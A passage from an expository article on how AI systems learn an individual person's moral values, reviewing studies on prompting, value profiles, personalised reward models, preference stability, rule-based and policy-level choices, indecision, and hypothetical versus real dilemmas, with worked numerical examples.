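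Some inconsistency does no harm, because the choice rule already allows for it. But if people are less consistent than the rule predicts, the learner becomes overconfident. Suppose Ana puts age first but is so torn between one child and two adults that she saves the child only 65% of the time, rather than the predicted 88%. Her answer then has a 35% chance of pointing to the wrong weights, rather than 12%. The learner still becomes 88% sure of whichever weights her answer points to, and chooses its next question accordingly.

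If people with either set of weights are this torn, the question actually provides only 0.07 bits. An easier question that seemed less than half as informative, at 0.2 bits, would teach the learner about three times as much if Ana answered it as consistently as the model expects. The learner could repeat a few hard questions to find out how consistent she is, but then it would save fewer questions overall.

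Hard questions also take longer to answer. In Li and colleagues' simulations with food choices, a learner that concentrated on near-ties did worse than one that ignored how close the options were. Both used only choices. Near-ties used up more of the time budget, and the first learner had to guess which questions were near-ties.

A learner that records response times has less need to ask about near-ties. In the table of drifts, the information in a timed answer equals its mean decision time, so the learner finds out as much about the drift from a minute Ana spends deciding easy questions as from a minute she spends deciding hard ones. It could therefore ask her more easy questions, although she would need time to read each one.

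## Language models that adapt to one person's morals

A learner has to know something about people in general to make sense of a few answers, however well it chooses its questions. Language models have learned a lot about people from their training text, so they might need fewer answers from Ana than the learners described so far. Developers can put her past judgments in a model's input, or have a model write a description of her values. They can also represent her as a short list of numbers in a reward model, which is trained to score an AI system's outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. Another option is to train a model on data from many people to make it better at learning about a new person.

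### Examples in the prompt

The simplest method needs no extra training. A developer pastes some of Ana's choices into the prompt, adds a new dilemma and asks the model to answer as she would. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model may use both abstraction and group knowledge, for example by inferring that Ana favours children and filling in the rest from patterns in its training data about people. But the developer can't see how the model combines the two and, unlike with a hierarchical model, can't set how much it relies on the group.

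*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested this method in its kidney-allocation experiment. Adding a person's 20 earlier decisions to the prompt barely changed accuracy, which was 58.6% without them and 58.4% with them, averaged over eight language models and 132 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nearly 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3 lost about as many. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers reached 77%, and the small neural network mentioned earlier reached 82%.

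This shows that the 20 answers contained a lot of information that the language models failed to use. But without a population baseline, the comparison can't show whether the network learned what set each person apart. Most people in such studies favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, so a network could score well by learning these common preferences from one person's answers.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) reports an even worse result for prompting. After ten examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted simulated people's preferences between chatbot answers no better than chance. But each simulated person liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, more or less at random, so knowing what real people value doesn't help predict these preferences.

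In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained human annotators judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or less harmful, or answered "neutral". Four language models then used between one and eight of an annotator's judgments as examples to predict others. Some examples included the annotator's spoken reasons, or a log of what the annotator clicked on and for how long. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

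| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Judgments, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, the setup that He and colleagues recommend, scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Those scores are 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model's scores without examples. Always answering "neutral" would have been right about 44% of the time on harmlessness.

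Collecting reasons took roughly five times as long per item. The extra time may still be worthwhile, because accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples, and several more judgments without reasons might therefore add little. The logs made predictions worse, even though they recorded timing, which can indicate how strong a preference is. He and colleagues point out that the models received raw lists of events, and that summaries such as total reading time might work better.

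Some of the gain came from using each annotator's own examples. When He and colleagues replaced them with somebody else's, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. But the models did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts each annotator's most common answer.

### Predicting values from other values

A larger test used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics including religion, politics and ethics. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model saw up to 200 of the person's statements and picked their likely position on 39 other questions.

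| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among people with similar statements | 73.7% |
| Small model trained on other people, with 200 statements | 74.7% |

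Even with 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that gives everyone the world's most common answer. The statements improved its predictions by nearly 9 points, but without them it was about 10 points below that rule. A large accuracy gain over the same model without examples therefore doesn't show that the model is better than a crude guess about people in general.

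The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73% on religious values and from 66% to 78% on ethical values, but left it at 58% on economic values. A person's religious beliefs are probably related closely enough that a model can infer the rest from a few statements.

The rule that looks for people with similar statements beat GPT-4o by 10 points, even though it has no understanding of language. But it used data on about 92,000 other people who had answered the same questions, and its accuracy fell to 70.4% when it had only 1,600 people to search. An agent would rarely have such data about everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may use the statements better.

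### Writing down a person's values

A profile expresses the abstraction as a written description of a person's values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the values that might explain some of a person's ratings. A smaller language model then predicted the person's other ratings from this description alone. They trained the smaller model on half of the people, which also taught it how people in general answer, and tested it on the rest.

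They measured how much each kind of information reduced the model's prediction error compared with a model that knew nothing about the person. On their four large data sets, the short text profiles achieved more than 70% of the reduction that came from showing the model the ratings themselves, though the ratings generally still led to better predictions.

The four data sets covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments. In the moral data set, each "rater" is a value, right or duty, such as individual liberty, rather than a person, and its ratings are verdicts on different acts. In one example, the question is whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. A profile that stresses individual liberty makes the verdict "moral" likely, while one that puts the collective good first makes it unlikely. Results on this data set are good evidence that a model can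 predict a verdict from a described value, but only weak evidence that it can infer the mix of values behind one person's verdicts.

Several profiles can also fit the same answers. Ana saved pedestrians three times, then saved a girl in the car instead of an elderly pedestrian. A model might write that she protects the vulnerable, or that she thinks adults who travel by car should bear the risks. Both descriptions fit all four answers, but they imply different choices between a frail passenger and a healthy pedestrian. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may choose arbitrarily between such explanations. Ana could read her profile and correct it if it was wrong. However, when people reviewed summaries of their film tastes, they liked the summaries better, but their choices did not become reliably easier to predict.

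### Asking in conversation

A model can also ask Ana about her values directly. Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). A language model interviewed participants with open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases, then used the conversation to predict their decisions in new cases. The moral task was about when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model often learned more from these interviews than from instructions the participants wrote themselves or examples they labelled.

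The main advantage of an interview over a fixed set of dilemmas is that people can bring up features nobody has listed. Ben, whose learner recorded only pedestrians, could say that he cares about children. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest combining such conversations with named dimensions like theirs, which would turn what Ben says into weights. Participants in the 2023 study also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This helps if Ana wants to work out what she thinks, but the interview may also change the views it is supposed to measure.

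### A person as a short list of numbers

Personalised reward models are the most similar of these systems to the earlier models of moral weights. A neural network scores each answer on a few dimensions that all users share, and each user has their own weight for each dimension. The answer's value to a user is the weighted sum of its scores.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split a user's weights into two parts:

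user's weights = population weights + personal deviation

Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to a man with a hopeless business plan. One is a unit more honest, and the other is a unit kinder. The population weights are 1 for honesty and 1.5 for kindness, so the more honest reply scores 0.5 less. Under the logistic choice rule, there is a 38% chance that a new user would prefer the more honest reply.

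Carla chooses the honest reply, and does the same in further comparisons like it. The model looks for the deviation δ that makes this total as small as possible:

misfit to Carla's choices + (λ/2)|δ|²

The misfit increases as her choices become less probable under the weights, and the second term penalises large deviations from the population. The results for λ = 2 are as follows.

| Honest replies chosen, in a row | Weight on honesty | Weight on kindness | Chance that she prefers the next honest reply |
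|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.62 | 78% |

This is another example of shrinkage. The penalty has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on the population weights, with a variance of 1/λ, which is 0.5 here.

The dimensions also let the model apply what it has learned to other cases. After Carla's first four choices, the predicted chance that she prefers the more honest of two equally kind replies rises from 73% to 84%. But those choices all set honesty against kindness, so the model attributed them equally to Carla caring more about honesty than other people do and caring less about kindness. If she only cares less about kindness, 84% is too high.

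Barreto and colleagues' model differs from Kim's mainly in that it learns the dimensions instead of having someone choose them by hand. They train a network on many people's comparisons to learn the dimensions and those people's weights together. They then freeze the dimensions and fit only the weights for a new person, using ordinary logistic regression. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does much the same. On the simulated people that GPT-4o and Gemini failed on, Barreto and colleagues' model was right about 70% of the time after ten examples.

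Keeping track of who gave each answer during training matters. Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to features from a reward model trained on everyone's pooled answers, and this worked no better than not personalising. Training a network only on what people prefer on average does little to preserve the features they disagree about.

*LoRe* (2025) adds the restriction that a user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so each user is modelled as a blend of the shared dimensions. If the only dimension favours the young, the model can't represent someone like Carla, who puts the old first. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with simulated users who had opposite tastes. With one dimension, LoRe's accuracy was 51%, while their own model, which allows negative weights, reached 89%, and LoRe's accuracy rose to match when a second dimension was added.

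### Do the personal weights help with real people?

Eldagla and colleagues tested their model on two datasets of real people's preferences between chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. The personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions in either.

The Community Alignment experiment used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The original reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly. Learning population weights from these people raised this to 67%, and adding each person's own deviation from those weights changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For people new to the model, fitting a deviation to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the population weights alone. Fitting it to as many as 50 comparisons still did not improve on the population weights.

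The method can find individual differences if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues gave two groups in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could have missed weaker differences. It also relied on features from an existing reward model, and those features may have lost much of what people disagree about, as the pooled features did in Barreto and colleagues' experiment.

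The study also casts doubt on earlier successes. In the software released with LoRe, a bug put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the chosen ones, so the model could use the punctuation to identify the preferred answer. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, the model's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging serves a typical user who may not exist. If half of the users want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, a compromise may please nobody. This is a good reason to want personalisation, but it doesn't show that a particular method achieves it. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that gives models a user's history, but LaMP doesn't test moral judgment. In Eldagla and colleagues' data, weights for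 an imaginary average user predicted real people's choices as well as weights fitted to each person did.

### Learning how to learn about people

A developer can train one model on many people's answers instead of fitting new weights for each person. In each training example, the model predicts one of a person's answers from some of their others. It learns which answers tend to go together, and this gives it a prior, much as a hierarchical model gets one by estimating the group norm and the correlations between weights.

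With this training, Jiang and colleagues' small model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, went from correctly predicting 54.3% of people's positions from 200 of their statements to predicting 74.7%, almost 10 points above the population baseline. Varying the number of statements during training also helped. Models that had always seen 200 did poorly when given fewer.

The people in the training data matter too. Models trained on a single continent usually did best or second best on people from that continent. The exception was the Oceania model, which was trained only on data from New Zealand and did poorly almost everywhere else. A model trained on the whole world matched or beat the regional models in every region. This fits the earlier point that a prior from one group can mislead a learner who applies it to another.

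Barreto and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. With a fixed number of people in the training data, collecting more answers from each can't remove all of the error in predictions for new people. The theory's error bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different person.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines this kind of training with user weights. A network takes a new person's few comparisons and produces a range of plausible weights without a separate fitting procedure. Unlike a single set of weights, the range can show that the model still has little information about Carla.

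A system can also build its prior while it is in use. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulated students who arrived one after another and asked 24 questions each. For every question, a tutor showed two answers in different teaching styles, and the student picked one. The tutor started with no data. After each session, it updated its estimate of what kinds of student exist and used that estimate as the prior for the next student. The prior was a mixture, like the one that placed Carla in a minority camp instead of halfway between two camps.

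Puech and colleagues scored the tutor on a scale where 0 means showing two styles at random and 100 means always showing the student's two favourites. It scored between 44 and 48 with students and topics not used in its development, a little over half the score of a similar tutor that was given the best settings for each student from the start. The students were played by language models, and a preference for worked examples isn't a moral value. But the same approach would suit the Moral Machine, since it has millions of short sessions from different people.

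### Values or stereotypes?

A model that predicts Ana's answers correctly may have inferred her values, or it may have guessed her demographic group and answered as a typical member would. The evidence that models do more than apply such stereotypes is fairly good, particularly for trained models. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their small model on people's demographic facts and another on their value statements. The first reached 67.4%, about 2.5 points above the population baseline, and the second reached 73.5%. Sorensen and colleagues found that profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five data sets that had both. Adding demographic facts made no significant difference when GPT-4o already had value statements.

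But in the same experiments, GPT-4o did about as well with a person's demographic facts as with 50 of their statements. When Jiang and colleagues offered it more finely graded answers, it did better with demographic facts (40.7%) than with 200 statements (35.6%). Among Sorensen and colleagues' data sets, the exception was political opinion, where party and ideology helped the model more than a profile did.

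Models also change their moral verdicts when told what kind of person to be. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave models personas and asked them to judge people who described their own moral dilemmas. Personas aged 60 tended to blame the narrator more. Authoritarian right-wing personas were the harshest, and libertarian left-wing ones were more lenient. Such differences may exist between real groups on average. But if a model learned that Ana was 60 and became harsher on her behalf, it would be relying on a generalization about her age group instead of her own moral views.

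Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these a model is doing. It could guess Ana's age and politics from her statements about church and taxes, then answer as a typical member of that group. A better test would check whether the model can predict where people of the same age, country and politics differ.

Sorensen and colleagues come close to this by sorting people into types based on their profiles. For judgments of toxic conversations, two types kept 60% of the useful information. When they used four types, these were spread almost evenly across demographic groups, so the model must have been using something other than demographics. For political opinions, the types largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives. In both data sets, assigning people to one of eight types predicted their answers about as well as giving everyone a separate profile. So even where the model avoids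 demographic stereotypes, it may still be relying on a person's type rather than their individual views.

### Who is predicted worst

Before training, Jiang and colleagues' small model was least accurate for people in South America and most accurate for those in Oceania. Training on data from people around the world raised accuracy most for South Americans, by 18 points, compared with 13 for people in Oceania. This narrowed the gap, which suggests that much of it was due to a lack of relevant data.

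More data of the same kind may not help people who disagree with those around them. In He and colleagues' study, accuracy on helpfulness, averaged over all setups, ranged from 39% for the hardest annotator to 66% for the easiest. The models did worse on annotators who often disagreed with the others, and on helpfulness they also did much worse on those who often answered "neutral". That label doesn't distinguish whether someone is torn, doesn't care or sees no difference.

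Between a fifth and a quarter of judgments went against the majority view of the item. On these, the models matched the annotator's answer about 36% of the time. He and colleagues count this as evidence of a personal signal, since a model that always followed the majority would get all of them wrong. But guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so such a model would hardly do better than chance when someone like Carla departs from the consensus.

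## Whether a few answers reveal a person's values

A learner may predict Carla badly because her answers don't express settled values. Every method so far assumes that people have fairly stable priorities and reveal them when they pick one of two imaginary options. Most also assume that a weighted sum roughly describes how people decide. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly with decisions about who should receive a kidney.

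### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants faced 60 dilemmas per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the dilemmas appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped left to right and their features listed in a different order. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

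Stability was measured as the share of occasions on which someone chose the patient they usually chose. It was about 99% for the repeated dilemmas on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial dilemmas in the larger study. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six dilemmas.

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can't fall below 50%. In the larger study, each repeated dilemma appeared up to 20 times, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. A person who picks their usual patient 86% of the time will give two different answers to the same question about 24% of the time.

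People's answers can change from day to day while their values stay the same. Participants changed their answers most on dilemmas where their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the logistic choice rule predicts. Under that rule, somebody with fixed weights and a utility difference of 1.8 between two patients picks the favoured one 86% of the time. On the controversial dilemmas, answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, typically 8 seconds instead of 6.

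Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they did the same with an artificial decision-maker that always applied one strict order of priorities.

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller study | Agreement, larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial decision-maker, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
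| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the first two rows as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But a person with fixed weights would also score below 88% if they answered near-ties inconsistently, which the artificial decision-maker never does.

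The gap between the last two rows is only about six points, but it probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The models of different people learned from up to ten times as many answers, so they contained less noise. If they had learned from one session each, they would probably have agreed less often.

The top row is discouraging for a learner with few answers. Even when a person is perfectly consistent, two models each trained on 60 of that person's answers make different predictions for more than one in ten pairs of patients.

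Some people change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports that 4 of its 20 interviewees changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Experience can also change people's minds, according to *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, which used realistic dilemmas with good or bad consequences. A learner that pools answers from before and after such a change may describe values that the person never held.

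### Rules of thumb

Most interviewees did not describe adding up fixed amounts for each feature. Half used thresholds or otherwise reshaped a feature before comparing patients. Several cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. In hard cases, some based their decision on a single important feature, while others gave each patient a point for every advantage. Many said assigning weights was closest to what they did, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

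A weighted sum can predict such people's choices quite well even though it misdescribes their values. Suppose Ben values a patient with dependents 2 units more than one without, and doesn't care how many dependents there are. A learner asks him about pairs of patients who differ only in dependents, with the three kinds of pair below equally common. If the learner fits a single weight per dependent, the best-fitting value is about 0.9.

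| Dependents | Ben chooses the patient with more | Weighted sum predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One against none | 88% | 71% |
| Two against none | 88% | 86% |
| Two against one | 50% | 71% |

The learner's probabilities are wrong, but its best guesses are as accurate as possible. It always guesses that Ben will pick the patient with more dependents. A learner that knew his real rule would be no more accurate, because Ben has no preference in the last row.

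Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent rules like Ben's. It first passes each feature through an editing function, a curve that it learns from the person's answers. Ben's curve for dependents would rise from 0 to 2 at the first dependent and then stay flat. The model adds up the edited values and applies the logistic choice rule:

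P(first patient) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ [hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − hᵢ(x₂ᵢ)]))

Here x₁ᵢ and x₂ᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and hᵢ is the editing function. The curve for one feature can also depend on another, so that extra years of life might count only for patients without dependents.

They tested the model on 55 people from the two kidney studies and on five simulated decision-makers who followed rules like those in the interviews.

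| Model | Smaller study | Larger study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with logistic choice | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Editing functions with logistic choice | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The editing functions clearly improved accuracy for the simulated people, who were designed to use such rules. For real people, they improved it by at most a percentage point. Perhaps real people rely on these rules less than the interviews suggest, or perhaps a weighted sum approximates the rules well enough, as it does for Ben. We can't tell which from accuracy on questions of the same kind. The model was also trained on 70% of each person's answers, out of up to 600 per person, so the test doesn't show that these curves can be recovered from a dozen answers.

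One interviewee described a rule that neither model can represent. This person looked at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of five years or less, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X beats Y because their years are close and X has more dependents. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because a difference of eight years is too large to ignore. If each patient had a score, X's would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's, which is impossible. So no model that scores patients separately can fit these choices, whatever features or curves it uses. Cousins and colleagues assume there are no such circles. They acknowledge that real choices sometimes contain them,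 but say their model describes how people would ideally like to decide. The interviewee might well agree and abandon the rule after noticing the circle, but the learner would then be modelling improved values instead of the ones behind the answers.

### Values that concern a whole policy

Even someone with stable weights may care about things that no single dilemma contains, such as Ana's wish for self-driving cars to spread deaths fairly between groups. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, because the person's preferred choice in one case depends on what happens in the others.

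Suppose a hospital needs a policy for giving each of two kidneys to a patient from town A or town B. Ana thinks it is very important that each town gets one, and values this at 0.9. She also slightly favours town A, where her family lives, so she values each kidney that goes there at an extra 0.05.

| Policy | Value from fairness | Value from town A's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
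| One each | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner asks Ana whether town A or town B should get the first of two kidneys, without saying where the second will go. Fairness adds 0.9 to the value of choosing whichever town won't get the second. If Ana gives both possibilities equal weight, the effects of fairness cancel out, leaving only her slight preference for A, her family's town. She answers A, and for the same reason she gives the same answer about the second kidney. The learner concludes that both should go to A, which is worth 0.10 to Ana, while giving one to each town would be worth 0.95.

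More questions of this kind won't show how much Ana values fairness, because she would give the same answers whether it was worth nothing to her or a thousand times as much as her family's town. Flanigan and Si's proof that separate dilemmas can't reveal some priorities applies to every priority that cancels out completely in this way.

A priority that only partly cancels out can be just as misleading. Suppose Ana has no family in either town and wants A to get 55% of the kidneys and B 45%, because A is slightly larger. She gives each policy a penalty by squaring the distance between each town's share and its target, then adding the two squares. The penalty is 0.005 if each town gets one kidney, 0.405 if A gets both and 0.605 if B gets both. Giving the first kidney to A instead of B therefore lowers the penalty by 0.6 if the second goes to B, and raises it by 0.4 if the second goes to A.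 On average, choosing A lowers the penalty, so Ana answers A to both questions. The learner then gives A everything, although she wanted a nearly equal split.

These results depend on how people answer a question that leaves out the rest of the policy. A real Ana might give the second kidney to B because she remembers giving the first to A. But a learner that treats the two answers as separate would infer that she doesn't care which town gets a kidney. It would be better to ask about whole policies, such as whether both kidneys should go to A or one to each town. That single answer would reveal her concern for fairness. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities, then using comparisons to learn how much each one matters. They leave the details to future work, and turning a vague idea such as "proportionate" into a formula would be hard even with Ana's help.

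### Torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si also consider what happens when people can't decide but have to pick an option. They measure the support for each option separately. Let s₁ be the total support for the first option, found by adding up the person's priorities in proportion to their weight and how strongly each favours that option, and let s₂ be the same total for the second. If s₁ + s₂ is small, nothing important is at stake and the person is indifferent. If the sum is large but s₁ and s₂ are nearly equal, the person is in conflict.

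In one of their simulations, a person is indifferent when the sum is below 0.25. The person is in conflict when the sum is at least 0.25 but the difference is less than a quarter of the sum. This gives the following for the two choices they contrast, with invented numbers.

| Whom or what should a runaway trolley spare? | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mother, or 1,000 strangers | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Conflict |
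| An old sandwich, or a plastic bag | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The difference is the same in both rows, which is why the usual model can't tell them apart.

Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8 they found signs on two or more of the three comparisons. These figures probably overstate how often people are undecided in general, because earlier participants had often changed their answers on two of the comparisons, and the interviewers designed the other to be a dilemma for each person.

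They then simulated people with five moral weights who had to pick an option even when undecided. When undecided, some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer, and others picked the candidate most like themselves. The learner treated every answer as if it followed the logistic choice rule.

| How undecided people chose | Value lost in an average decision | Value lost in the worst decision |
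|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, but the worst ones matter more for an agent that will face unusual cases, because a learner can do well on most decisions and still get a few badly wrong. The learner's estimates of the weights were also off, by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error.

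Letting people say that they can't decide avoids these distortions and can also speed up learning. If Ana saves one child over two adults, the learner finds out only that the extra value she puts on a child probably exceeds the value of one adult life. If she says she can't choose, the learner finds out that the two are about equal, which sets both an upper and a lower limit on that extra value.

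With both thresholds at 0.4 instead of 0.25, a learner that used such reports reduced the total error in the five weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. A learner that received forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its assumptions about how the simulated people behaved were exactly right. Discarding the undecided answers was worse still, with an error of 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" option would be enough for learning the weights. The distinction might still matter for an agent acting for Ana, which could toss a coin when she is indifferent but should probably ask her when she is torn.

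The size of the gain depends on generous assumptions. The learner chose its questions by active learning, and the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of deciding. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most questions, the learner with ideal forced answers did better.

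### Imagined choices and real ones

None of the kidney choices affected a real patient. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether answers to imaginary dilemmas predict what people do when they think the consequences are real. In versions of the trolley problem, 208 participants said whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. They then chose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking a single mouse instead. For some participants this choice was also imaginary, while the others believed the shock was real, although no mouse received one (Bialek, 2019).

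Participants were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone when the choice was imaginary as when they thought it was real. Their answers to the trolley problems did not predict the real choice, but did predict some of what participants thought and felt about it. Taken at face value, these results suggest that Ana's answers about imaginary crashes would not help a learner much in predicting her choices in real ones.

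Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, reanalysed the data and challenged this reading. If realism breaks the link between answers and behaviour, the trolley answers should predict the imaginary mouse choice better than the real one. They found no significant difference in how well the answers predicted the two choices. People's views on sacrificing a human being may be a poor guide to how they treat mice, real or imaginary. Bostyn and colleagues noted in a 2019 reply that fewer participants had faced the imaginary mouse choice. With a small comparison group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Each participant also made only one choice about mice, and a single choice is a noisy measure of a person's values.

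Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that three of their own papers had compared imaginary and real trolley problems before the mouse study. They also note that Bostyn and colleagues changed the victims to mice and the harm to an electric shock. People may well choose differently when the victims are human, so a learner can't simply use the gap between imaginary and real choices found with mice to correct Ana's answers about car crashes.

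Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, object that the mouse study rests on a misunderstanding of what these dilemmas are for. Psychologists use them to investigate, for example, why people reliably disapprove of pushing one person off a footbridge to save five. That is a good defence of trolley problems as a research tool, but it doesn't help an agent predict what Ana would want done in a real emergency.

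### When prediction is enough

A learner that predicts what people will choose may not need to describe how they think. The weighted sum correctly predicted about nine in ten kidney decisions, although many people say they decide differently. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for applications like online recommender systems.

A learner can make poor predictions about cases unlike those it learned from. Ben's learner learned only from cases in which patients had at most two dependents. Suppose it has to choose between a patient with six dependents and a patient with one who would live much longer, and Ben values the extra years at 3 units. He would choose the second patient 95% of the time. Even if the learner has the correct value for the years, its weight of 0.9 per dependent gives the first patient an advantage of 4.5 units, so it predicts that he will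 choose the second only 18% of the time. Its accuracy on earlier cases would not have revealed this error. Similarly, a learner could predict all of Ana's answers about single kidneys and still recommend a policy she would consider grossly unfair.

A model that only predicts can also produce explanations that people would reject. If the explanation for choosing a patient is that she has two dependents instead of one, Ben will disagree with the reason even if he likes the choice. This matters in kidney allocation because, as Cousins and colleagues point out, there is no correct answer to check the model against. People have to judge it partly by its reasoning. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like a human".

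Cousins and colleagues' curves would give Ben a reason closer to his own, but the team hasn't yet tested whether users understand the curves or trust them more. Ben's own account may be wrong too. In the interviews, people explained only three choices each, too few to check whether they follow the rules they describe.

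## Knowing a person's values, adopting them and acting on them

Even a learner with a perfect model of Ana's values must still decide what to do with it. Ana's daughter Mia may learn that her mother puts family first and adopt that value herself. A con artist could learn the same thing and use it to cheat Ana. An assistant could act on it for Ana without caring about her family.

### Moving towards the people one values

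In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' theory, once a learner like Mia has inferred how much other people care about principles such as kin and in-group, she uses those weights to set her own. In what they call external alignment, she tries to make the following as large as possible:

U = −Σᵢ αᵢ Σₚ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

Here wₚ is the weight she is considering for principle p, wᵢₚ is person i's weight on it, and αᵢ is how much she currently values person i. The inner sum measures how far her values are from person i's, and the outer sum counts that distance more for people she values more. If the α values stay fixed, she does best by averaging everybody's weights in proportion to α.

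Suppose Mia values Ana at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2. Ana puts a weight of 0.05 on all people and Ben puts 0.30, so Mia's weight becomes 0.10. If Mia also comes to admire a campaigner whose weight is 0.45, and values the campaigner at 1, Mia's weight rises to about 0.28.

The α values change, though, because Mia's new weights affect whom she values. A small child may at first be attached only to her mother. If she takes on her mother's concern for the in-group, she starts to value its other members, and their weights then enter the average too.

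In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations, each of the 20 people in the society raised one child. Children strongly attached to their caregiver ended up with the caregiver's values, while weakly attached children ended up close to their group's average. The researchers then added a saintly figure who cared about everyone. Children moderately attached to this figure combined the figure's values with their caregiver's, and strongly attached children mostly adopted the figure's. A demagogue could narrow people's concern in the same way.

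### Changing principles to fit attachments

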